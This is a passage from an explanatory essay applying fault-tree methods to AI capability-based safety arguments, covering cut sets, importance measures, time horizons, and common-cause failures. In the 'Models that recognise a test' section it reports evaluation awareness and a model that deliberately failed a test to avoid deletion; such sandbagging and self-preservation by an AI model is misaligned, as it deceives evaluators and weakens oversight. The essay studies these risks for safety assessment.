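Multiplying out gives the minimal cut sets {G, N, E} and {G, U, E}. Only G and E are in both sets, so only they are necessary events. The minimal path sets are {G}, {E} and {N, U}, so blocking the agent's access requires stopping both the intrusion and the accomplice.

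If the four events are independent, the chance that the agent gets in is 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.03 = 0.37, and P(T) = 0.2 × 0.37 × 0.05 = 0.0037. If we don't know how the events depend on each other, the best upper limit on P(T) is the probability of the less likely necessary event, 0.05, which is more than 13 times as high. P(T) would reach 0.05 if an agent able to carry out the shutdown could always plan it too and always had an accomplice. The first condition is quite plausible, since skills tend to appear together in AI models.

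Now suppose the developer trains the agent so that it cannot break into networks. Blocking N leaves P(T) = 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.003. This may be the most alarming capability on the list, but removing it lowers the probability of the disaster by only 19%. The dependence-free limit does not change, because the route through the accomplice could still have a probability of 0.05.

### Importance measures

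Engineers have standard ways of ranking events by how much they contribute to the top event. *Fussell–Vesely importance*, as Andrews and Lunt define it, is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event has occurred, divided by the probability of the top event. *Birnbaum importance* is the probability of the top event if the event is certain to occur, minus its probability if the event cannot occur. Assuming independence, the grid example gives:

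| Event | Probability | Fussell–Vesely | Birnbaum | P(T) if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, planning | 0.2 | 1 | 0.0185 | 0 |
| N, own intrusion | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| U, accomplice | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| E, execution | 0.05 | 1 | 0.074 | 0 |

A necessary event always has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 1, because no cut set can occur without it. Entirely removing a capability with a value of 1 would remove all the risk in the tree, while a lower value is the largest fraction of the risk that removal could eliminate. N has a value of 0.27, but blocking it reduces the risk by only 19%, because in some of the cases where the agent breaks in by itself, it also has an accomplice and would succeed anyway. Because cases can overlap in this way, the values can add up to more than 1 and are not shares of the risk.

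A developer may only be able to weaken a capability rather than block it, in which case Birnbaum importance is more informative. Lowering the probability of E by 0.01 lowers P(T) by 0.00074, four times as much as the same reduction in G. Proportional reductions in E and G are equally effective, since halving the probability of either halves P(T). This equality also depends on independence. If the dependence between the events is unknown, halving G from 0.2 to 0.1 leaves the upper limit on P(T) at 0.05, while halving E lowers it to 0.025. A developer who cannot justify assuming independence therefore has a reason to work on E, even though the two capabilities have the same Fussell–Vesely importance.

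These scores describe the current tree. If better staff vetting eliminated accomplices, N's Fussell–Vesely importance would rise from 0.27 to 1, and training the agent not to break into networks would become a complete defence. N would not have stood out on either importance measure beforehand, but the path set {N, U} does show that the two defences together block the top event.

### Necessary for one accident or for all of them

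Even if an investigation finds that a past accident would not have happened without some capability, that capability may not be necessary for the hazard, so removing it may not rule the hazard out. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) helps to explain why. It applies Halpern and Pearl's theory of causation, which concerns why a particular outcome came about, given what else was the case at the time.

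The theory has three versions. In the one that Caltais and colleagues connect most closely to the tree's logic, a cause is a smallest set of events that occurred and without which the top event would not have occurred. Suppose that the agent could not break in and shut down the grid with an accomplice's help. G, U and E have occurred, and each is a cause by itself. Investigators could correctly report that this shutdown would have failed without the accomplice, but not that every shutdown requires one. If the agent could also have broken in by itself, the causes would be {G}, {E} and {N, U}, and the accomplice alone would no longer be a cause.

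Caltais and colleagues conclude that minimal cut sets "are not causes". A minimal cut set is a potential route to failure, whereas a cause belongs to a failure that has happened. They define a necessary event as one that would, by itself, be a cause of every accident the tree allows. They also prove that every event in any minimal cut set is a cause in at least one possible accident, so being a cause of one accident is very weak evidence that an event is necessary.

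Caltais and colleagues also find that two trees with identical minimal cut sets can differ in their causes under the older versions of the theory, because the theory treats intermediate events as real events that something might cause directly. They suggest that such direct causing could represent a mistake in the model, where an intermediate event occurs although none of its listed causes has. In the grid example, "the agent gets into the control network" is an intermediate event, and a password left in a shared document would bring it about without N or U. If the tree similarly omitted a cause of an event above E, then E would be necessary in the tree but not in reality.

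### What the argument assumes

Suppose that someone has done the algebra and a certain capability belongs to every minimal cut set on the list. To conclude that an AI system cannot cause the hazard, they still need four premises:

1. The listed minimal cut sets are all there are.
2. The hazard is monotone, so that taking a capability away never opens a new route to it.
3. The system lacks the capability.
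4. It will continue to lack the capability for as long as the conclusion is supposed to hold.

The theorem guarantees the conclusion if all four are true, and it provides no evidence for any of them.

Leaving even an unlikely event off the list can cause a large error. Suppose the agent could hire a contractor to carry out the shutdown, with an independent probability of 0.02, and the analyst left this out. The analyst would expect blocking E to reduce the risk to zero, but it would leave a risk of 0.2 × 0.37 × 0.02, or about 0.0015, which is 40% of the original estimate.

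Testing has to establish whether the system lacks the capability. In the weaker version of the argument, the upper limit on the risk is the probability assigned to the system having the capability. If an expert is 95% sure that a model lacks it, the limit is 5%. To show by this argument alone that a disaster has less than a one in a million chance, a developer must show that the capability has less than a one in a million chance of being present.

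The last premise is easy to overlook because a fault tree doesn't represent time. The grid example covers a year, so E has to be absent for the whole year, including after any updates. If the agent gained the ability to carry out the shutdown, P(E) would become 1. With everything else unchanged and independent, P(T) would rise from 0.0037 to 0.074, a factor of 20. The upper bound that doesn't assume independence would rise to 0.2, the probability of G. A developer whose safety argument relied only on the absence of E might have done nothing about planning, intrusion or accomplices, and would have to start on them after the agent already had the capability.

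### When less capability is more dangerous

Monotonicity gets less attention than the other premises, partly because it is a natural assumption in engineering, where broken parts rarely make a machine safer. *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (2024) mentions an exception, in which a pump failure may prevent an explosion by stopping fuel from reaching a failing engine.

Engineers mostly keep such cases out of their trees by convention. Andrews and Lunt teach a "no miracles" rule, under which the analyst assumes that a component works normally if its normal working would contribute to the accident. If a valve fails and lets gas through towards an ignition source, the analyst does not count on a blocked pipe to stop it. This caution is sensible, but it makes a conventional fault tree monotone whether or not the hazard is.

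There are good reasons to doubt that limiting one AI capability rules out a hazard, because AI systems can also do harm by being bad at things. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to look for both competence-based hazards, where a system succeeds at something people do not want, and incompetence-based hazards, where it fails at something they do want. The two can combine. For example, a system that plans well but understands side effects poorly may carry out an unsafe plan very effectively. The missing skill is then one of the conditions for the harm, and a fault tree made only of capabilities omits it.

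To include such a condition, the analyst needs a NOT gate, whose output occurs if its input does not. Jahanian gives the example of a gas pipe with an isolation valve. If there is a leak (L), the valve should close. If it fails to close (V), gas escapes and explodes if something ignites it (I). If the valve does close, pressure builds up behind it, and a relief valve should release the gas safely. If the relief valve fails (R), the pipe bursts next to a permanent source of ignition. Writing V′ for "the isolation valve works",

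explosion = L·V·I + L·V′·R

An exact description of this tree requires *prime implicants*, because ordinary minimal cut sets contain only failures. A prime implicant is a smallest combination of events occurring and events not occurring that guarantees the top event. Here the prime implicants are {L, V, I}, {L, V′, R} and {L, R, I}. The last, which is easy to miss, means that a leak, a failed relief valve and an ignition source together guarantee an explosion whether or not the isolation valve works. Jahanian considers it mathematically correct but unrealistic, since the state of the isolation valve would determine the outcome first.

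A perfect isolation valve does not prevent the explosion, because it leaves L·R, although an analyst who looked only at {L, V, I} would conclude that it does. With Jahanian's illustrative probability of 0.05 for each failure, the explosion has a probability of 0.0025 however reliable the isolation valve is, so the valve's Birnbaum importance is zero. If the relief valve were more likely to fail than the escaping gas was to ignite, the importance would be negative, and a more reliable isolation valve would make an explosion more likely. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) notes that Birnbaum proposed the concept mainly for coherent systems, in which this cannot happen.

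A common shortcut is to delete V′ from the list, leaving {L, V, I} and {L, R}, because failures are rare and "the valve works" is almost certain. In Jahanian's example, the shortcut raises the estimate only from 0.0025 to about 0.0026. With AI capabilities, neither presence nor absence is almost certain in general, so the shortcut could overstate the risk considerably. It still keeps the route through R on the list, whereas a tree drawn without NOT gates might have omitted that route.

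Consider another invented case, an agent that maintains a hospital's computers. The top event is that the agent destroys all the hospital's backups. Let K be the ability to work out which systems depend on which. Suppose that an agent with this ability destroys the backups only if it has a harmful aim (M), and that an agent without it destroys them only if someone gives it a clean-up task with permission to delete files (D). Then

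T = K·M + K′·D

If M has a probability of 0.001 and D a probability of 0.02, an agent destroys the backups with probability 0.001 if it has the ability and 0.02 if it doesn't. Removing the ability, perhaps to make sabotage harder, therefore makes the loss 20 times as likely. If M had a probability of 0.1 instead, removing the ability would make the loss one-fifth as likely. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the agent and the hospital, and can't be determined from a list of dangerous capabilities.

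The theorem still holds in a modified form. Blocking an event blocks the top event if and only if every prime implicant requires that event to occur. In the gas example, every prime implicant requires the leak L, so preventing leaks prevents the explosion, and P(T) ≤ P(L) still holds. K does not meet the condition, because {K′, D} requires its absence and {M, D} does not include it. An analyst can therefore drop the assumption of monotonicity, but only by looking for harms caused by a lack of capability and adding them to the tree.

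Monotonicity, the premise that reducing a capability never raises the risk, is more plausible when the analyst defines the top event narrowly. If the top event is a deliberate attack with a novel pathogen, it is hard to see how knowing less biology would help the attacker. If it is any release of a dangerous pathogen, it also includes accidents from clumsy laboratory work, and poor advice from a model could contribute to those. But a bound based on the narrow definition covers less of what people are worried about. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence-based hazards to cause the larger harms. If they are right, the premise is more plausible for the worst disasters than for more ordinary ones.

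Their framework also includes a "bottleneck analysis", which examines what harms become possible when one aspect of an AI system at a time is raised to its highest plausible level and the others are held fixed. This is a good way to find capabilities that could open new routes to harm. To test a single-capability bound, the analyst also needs to set that capability to its lowest level and work out what the system would do in situations where it would otherwise have relied on the capability. For the hospital agent, one such situation is a request to free up disk space when it cannot tell a backup from a redundant copy.

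## Treating an AI capability as a basic event

Two premises of a single-capability bound are that the AI system lacks the capability now and that it will continue to lack it for as long as the conclusion has to hold. In a fault tree, both are claims about a basic event, which has the value 0 or 1. A binary value suits an AI capability less well than it suits a relay, whose contacts have either stuck together or not, because a model that fails at a task today may succeed tomorrow with a better prompt, another tool, more money or a few more tries.

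### From a sliding scale to yes or no

The best-known graded measure of AI ability is the *time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Task length here is the time the professionals need, which measures how hard the task is for people, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

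Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β·log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, α is higher for abler agents, and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. For an agent with a 50% horizon of h, the equation then reduces to

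p = h / (h + t)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks, 9% of ten-hour tasks and 1% of hundred-hour tasks.

To turn this into a basic event, an analyst has to choose a threshold. If "capable" means succeeding at least half the time, this agent can't do ten-hour tasks and the event has the value 0. If it means at least one time in twenty, the same agent can do them and the value is 1. With either threshold, an agent just below it gets the same value in the tree as one that never succeeds.

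A success rate also depends on the conditions of the test. Before METR measures a model, it chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and adjusts it to remove failures that have nothing to do with ability. It limits the time and the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and checks afterwards that the token budget was large enough. Rausand wants a top event to specify what, where and when, and a capability should be specified in a similar way. "The model can do X" is too vague for a fault tree, but "An agent built on this model, with web access and a budget of $1,000, does X at least once in 300 tries" would be specific enough.

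### Repeated attempts

The number of tries can matter more than anything else in that definition. Suppose that an agent succeeds at a task 1% of the time, which sounds close to inability. If the tries are independent, the chance that 300 of them all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

In fault tree terms, the attempts are 300 inputs to an OR gate.

Real attempts are not independent, though. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the horizon of an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts may help little on the tasks it always failed. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this by modelling repeated runs as correlated. Their model draws a success probability for each pair of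 agent and task from a beta distribution and uses it for every run of that pair.

The table applies their formula to an average success rate of 1%. The correlation of 0.1 is invented. The last column shows the extreme case, in which the agent either always succeeds at the task or never does.

| Tries | Independent | Correlation of 0.1 | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
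| 100 | 63% | 21% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 28% | 1% |

So the 95% is a pessimistic figure, but even with a moderate correlation the chance of success is far above 1%. Changing the prompt, the tools or the whole approach between tries makes them less correlated, which moves the chance of success back towards the figure in the independent column.

Repetition helps only if failure has little consequence and success is easy to recognise. Writing a program that can be checked automatically meets both conditions, but breaking into a grid's control network meets neither, and the first clumsy attempt may alert the operators. An analyst should therefore use the chance of success over a whole campaign for hazards where failures matter little, and something nearer the single-try rate where the first failure ends the campaign.

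### The model and the attacker

So far the event has been that the model can do C. The hazard requires a different event, that C is available to whoever would cause the harm. For example, Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Both versions have the same underlying abilities, but ordinary users have access to fewer of them.

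A capability's availability can also change while the model stays the same. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier version, Fable 5, by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company wanted fewer false alarms and still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, so the added risk may be small. But any safety argument that depended on those blocks would have needed rechecking immediately.

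If C can come from several places, one basic event becomes an OR gate:

C = M·S + H + X + W

Here M is the event that the developer's model can do C, S that its safeguards fail to stop the attacker, H that a skilled person helps, X that another AI model supplies C, and W that ordinary software supplies it. Suppose the probability is 0.05 for M·S, 0.04 for H, 0.03 for X and 0.01 for W. These numbers are invented, and the four events are assumed to be independent. The probability that C is available is then about 0.124. Removing C from the developer's model lowers this to about 0.078, a reduction of 37%.

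C may still be necessary for the hazard, in which case P(T) ≤ P(C) still holds. But P(C) is now the probability of the whole gate, and a developer who has tested only its own model has evidence about only part of one input. Wisakanto and colleagues worry about X in particular. They cite a 2024 analysis that found closed models only slightly ahead of open ones, and warn that dangerous abilities could spread quickly from the leading models to widely accessible ones.

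The harder C is to find outside the developer's model, the stronger the single-capability bound is. If hardly anyone has the skill, H is improbable. If the developer's model is the most capable in the world and can't do C, X is improbable too, at least for now. This is a good reason to build thresholds around rare expertise, as Anthropic does for novel weapons.

A developer can reasonably say that it is responsible only for its own model, not for other sources of C. It is then estimating how much its model adds to the risk, which is the difference between the probability of the hazard with the model and without it. That difference does not limit the total probability of the hazard.

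The same gate applies when the AI system itself would cause the harm. If the grid agent cannot carry out the shutdown, it could hire a contractor or call another model to do it.

### What failed tests show

An inability claim needs an upper bound on what the system can do, but tests naturally give lower bounds. If a model completes a task, it can do at least that much, while a failure shows only that one set-up, with one budget and a certain number of tries, did not get the model to do it.

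Failures can support an upper bound if the tester gave the model at least as much help as an attacker would, but a low bound takes many failures. METR makes six runs per task, which is enough to fit a curve across more than a hundred tasks. If an agent fails six independent tries at one task, however, its true success rate could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 straight failures, the limit falls to about 1%.

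As the repeated-attempts example showed, 1% may be far too high. An attacker with 300 independent tries has less than a 5% chance of success only if the success rate per try is below about 0.017%. To establish that by testing alone, a developer would need to observe roughly 17,500 consecutive failures. A developer could manage this for a short automated test, but not for a trial in which human experts work alongside the model for days.

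Karnofsky's shortcut is to test a skill that the dangerous task requires. This avoids some of these problems, because a clear failure on an easy test is better evidence than a failure on a hard one. The shortcut works only if the task really requires the skill and the model really lacks it.

Wisakanto and colleagues criticize current methods for often relying on selective testing and struggling with "unelicited risks", which are risks that nobody has yet brought out in the system. Their objection applies well beyond biology. A tester chooses which tasks to try, so the resulting upper bound covers only those tasks and sufficiently similar ones.

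### Models that recognise a test

A failure would not be genuine if the model had noticed the test and held back. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations examine how a model behaves when it could do something its developer would not want.

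Earlier figures were lower, but they measure different things and don't form a single trend. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites the Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor's figures were 72% and 11%. If models recognise tests more often and mention it less, evaluators can't rely on what a model writes to tell whether it has noticed.

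The 96% figure is weaker evidence against inability claims than it appears. It comes from tests of behaviour, whereas an inability claim relies on tests of skill, and a model can recognise a skill test and still try its best. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without believing it. If it considers this in nearly every test, it might do so just as often in ordinary use, and then it could not reliably limit its good behaviour to tests.

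Still, models sometimes fail tests deliberately. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system aware of evaluations and capable of deception could appear benign in tests and act differently once deployed. It wants outside evaluators to have "white-box" access, meaning they could examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

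A fault tree should treat "the model failed the test" and "the model lacks the capability" as separate events. The probability that the capability is present has to include the chance that the model had it but didn't show it. If that chance is 2%, no number of failed tests of the same kind can bring the probability below 2%.

### Anthropic's higher biology threshold

The most closely watched inability claim of 2026 concerns biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic describes the two thresholds it uses in the system card for Mythos 5.1 (the document it published about the model's tests and risks). A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons.

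Anthropic has judged several models to be above CB-1 and below CB-2. It called this a "much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold either.

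A fault tree with CB-2 as a basic event would give it the value 0 every time. The 0 leaves out the most worrying statement in the series, that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to capable attackers. If the chance of a successful attack rises steadily with the quality of the help, a model just below the threshold adds nearly as much risk as one just above it.

The evidence on Mythos 5.2 came partly from trials with experts, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Participants worked with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working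 days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

By the graders' estimate, the model's help was nearly 80% more valuable than that of a model released seven weeks earlier, but the yes-or-no answer stayed the same. The teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the products and tools around the model. A team with software that worked better might have got more out of the same model, which is a reason to treat the results as a lower bound.

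Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, but wants to know what higher number would have counted as crossing it. Mowshowitz also expects that someone will eventually find a way around these models' characteristic failures, and that this will produce a step change. Mowshowitz doubts that tests like these would detect it in advance.

This doubt seems well founded, because the verdict rests on a few persistent weaknesses. If an attack needs both wide technical knowledge and good judgement, and the model lacks only the judgement, the measured help it gives can grow slowly for years and the danger can still arrive suddenly when its judgement improves. Anthropic's risk report lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". A published rule for what counts as crossing the threshold would not prevent this, but it would let outsiders see how close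 a model was to crossing it.

Developers can reasonably reply that they add safeguards before a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5, even though it judged that none of these models reached CB-2. In cybersecurity, it gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It also repeats its tests for each new model and brings in experts to find problems that an automated test would miss.

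These precautions help. An attacker who relies on the model now needs the model to have the capability and the safeguards to fail (M·S), so safety no longer depends only on the model's inability. Repeated testing is better at catching gradual progress than a jump between releases. Comparisons over time also need care because Anthropic updated its threshold for novel weapons in 2026. A revision may well improve a threshold, but two verdicts of "not crossed" might then refer to different thresholds.

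### How long a bound lasts

Even a correct inability claim has an expiry date. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a task is k times longer than the present horizon and the trend holds, the horizon reaches it after

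3.6 × log₂(k) months

For a task ten times beyond present reach, log₂(10) is 3.32, so the wait is about 12 months. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, while noting that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. The difference matters a great deal to anyone planning safeguards:

| Distance beyond the present horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
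|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 23 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 47 months | 24 months |

The growth rate is more reliable than the starting point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the tenfold gap, a 10% error in the doubling time would move the expiry date by little more than a month, and a 2.3-fold error in the horizons would move it by more than four months.

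Progress is also uneven. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes a forecast made in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. The forecast turned out to be good, since METR's November figure for the best public models was up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. But the horizon rose from five hours to 12 in only two and a half months, when the 3.6-month trend would have predicted an increase of about 60%.

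The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were still too hard for the model. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. This makes inability claims harder to support, since a test that a model mostly passes provides little evidence of where its ability ends.

The trend might steepen further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities have been advancing at roughly twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. The 3.6-month figure must already include some of this acceleration. If the feedback continues, 12 months is too long an estimate.

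There are also reasons not to apply the number mechanically. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and agents do worse on messier work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points, so a horizon measured in software can't be used to predict when a model could replace a weapons expert. Nguyen and Fithian add that increasing the horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard. Tasks between two and 30 minutes long differ very little in difficulty for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. They do not dispute the exponential growth. But a bound would expire early if difficulty also rises little across some range of longer tasks, and would last longer if it rises steeply.

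"Reached" in this calculation means a 50% chance of success, which is a very late point to start worrying. Under the simplified curve used earlier, an agent already succeeds about 9% of the time on tasks ten times longer than its horizon, so a safety argument that needs the success rate to stay below 1% has already failed for those tasks. Even with a doubling time of only 3.6 months, the success rate passes 1% about two years before it reaches 50%. The far end of a fitted curve is poor evidence for an exact rate, but the 1% limit is clearly crossed before the 50% date.

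A bound can also stop holding without a new model, because better scaffolds, larger budgets and looser safeguards all raise what users can get from an existing one. Wisakanto and colleagues call this sort of problem a "time-varying failure surface", in contrast to machinery whose failure rates an engineer can look up. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can keep improving it after the developer has finished testing.

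A developer can allow for some of this by calculating a safety margin. Suppose it tests every three months and needs another three to build and install stronger safeguards. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon could grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in that time. If the measured horizon might also be too low by a factor of 2.3, the developer should start work on the safeguards when the dangerous task is still about seven times longer than the measured horizon. With a seven-month doubling time, about four times would have been enough.

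## Common causes and correlated capabilities

When a hazard requires two capabilities, a developer that doubts its model lacks one may test for the other as a backup. If tests suggest that the model lacks both, the hazard can occur only if both results are wrong. If each result has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. But two tests that use the same software or the same graders may well be wrong together.

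Engineers encountered this problem with backup pumps and generators. In a *common-cause failure*, several basic events occur together because they share a cause. Vesely and colleagues give the examples of an operator who miscalibrates every sensor and a steam line that breaks and disables all the instruments in a control panel. Stamatelatos and colleagues add check valves that were installed backwards and not tested afterwards. If the tree already contains the shared cause, as the fire pumps' tree contains their engine, the algebra accounts for it. Shared causes that the analyst has left out are dangerous because a cut set then appears to require several separate failures when one could be enough.

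### Three identical timers

Vesely and colleagues illustrate this with a control box that gives three motors a 60-second test. A relay, K3, starts the test and should open after 60 seconds to end it. If K3 sticks, there are three timers as a backup, KT1, KT2 and KT3. Any one of them can cut the power to another relay, K1, which shuts the system down. The top event is that motor 2 runs for longer than 60 seconds. Two more relays, K2 and K5, carry the current to that motor, and S1 is the starting switch. The tree has seven minimal cut sets:

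{K5, K2}, {K5, K1}, {K5, KT2}, {K5, S1}, {K3, K1}, {K3, S1}, {K3, KT1, KT2, KT3}

If the timers are identical, one cause could disable all three. Vesely and colleagues point out that the last cut set, which looks by far the least likely because it needs four failures, would then behave like a two-event cut set.

Suppose that every component fails with probability 10⁻³ (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, the four-event cut set has a probability of 10⁻¹². If one timer failure in ten comes from a defect that all the timers share, they fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, and the cut set's probability rises 100,000-fold to 10⁻⁷. The total hardly changes, because the other six cut sets contribute 10⁻⁶ each.

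A defect shared by the relays could matter much more. K1, K2, K3 and K5 are all relays, and three of the two-event cut sets consist of two relays whose contacts have stuck closed. If the relays are identical too, and one relay failure in ten comes from a shared defect, a single cause with probability 10⁻⁴ keeps the motor running. The total then rises from 6 × 10⁻⁶ to more than 10⁻⁴. Common causes matter most for small cut sets, where one cause can produce both failures in a pair.

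Vesely and colleagues find cut sets that are vulnerable to a common cause by labeling each component with things it might share with others, such as its manufacturer, location, maintenance staff and sensitivity to heat or dirt. A computer then picks out the cut sets whose members all share a label. An analyst still has to decide which of these shared causes are credible, which Vesely and colleagues call the hardest and slowest step. They look only for causes that would trigger every event in a cut set, because a cause that leaves one event out cannot produce the top event by itself.

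They also warn that assuming independence gives the best case. If a tree has no single-event cut sets, its calculated probability may be far too low. They recommend using that probability to compare designs, but not as an absolute estimate.

### The beta factor

The most common way to put a number on shared causes is the *beta factor*, written β. Stamatelatos and colleagues define it as the fraction of a component's failure rate that is common to all the similar components. If each component fails with probability Q, shared causes account for βQ and separate causes for (1 − β)Q. A redundant pair fails if the shared cause occurs or if both components fail separately:

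P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

With Q = 10⁻³ and β = 0.1, the probability that both components fail is 10⁻⁴ + 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about 10⁻⁴. Assuming independence would give 10⁻⁶, which is a hundred times too low. Shared causes account for only a tenth of each component's failures, but for more than 99% of the cases in which both fail.

The formula also shows which improvements are worth making. A third identical component would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. If β stayed the same, cutting each component's failure probability tenfold would cut the pair's only about tenfold, to 10⁻⁵, rather than the hundredfold expected if failures were independent. Halving β would halve the pair's failure probability. Once a system has one backup, making the components less alike is therefore usually better than adding more of them.

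Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a system of three components that each fail with probability 10⁻³, where a failure has a 1% chance of being shared by all three. The probability that all three fail is then 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times the 10⁻⁹ expected if failures were independent. If the chance of sharing is 0.1%, the probability is still 1,000 times the independent figure. They advise analysts to add a common-cause event for any group of identical active components, such as pumps or motor-driven valves. An analyst who is unsure whether this event matters can vary its probability and see how much the top event's probability changes.

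The beta factor is crude because it treats every shared cause as disabling the whole group. But a bad batch of parts might affect only four pumps out of ten. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention the Multiple Greek Letter and alpha-factor models, which distinguish failures that affect groups of different sizes. Those models need more data, and little exists for a new kind of system.

### A fire, a flood and 27 programs

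On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and the flame ignited the foam sealant. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged some 1,600 cables. Cables for separate safety systems ran through the same space, so one of the reactors lost its emergency core cooling systems. Its operators kept the core covered with water using pumps that normally served other purposes.

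The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) released its draft report seven months before the Browns Ferry fire. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), the draft considered large electrical fires but did not quantify them. The final report added an analysis, which the Commission found made no significant difference to the results. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), who reviewed the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, were not convinced that fires contributed so little. But they also cited Browns Ferry as evidence that the study could be too pessimistic, because it gave no credit for people's ability to adapt during an accident.

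On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut external power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site, and only one of the plant's 13 generators kept supplying power. Nobody could improvise fast enough to prevent the cores of three reactors from melting over the following days. A fault tree that treated these failures as independent would have made the loss of external power and a dozen generators look extremely improbable. The designers had included some variety, as two of the lost generators were cooled by air instead of seawater and stood in a different building. Those two stayed dry, but the water reached the switchgear that connected them to the reactors.

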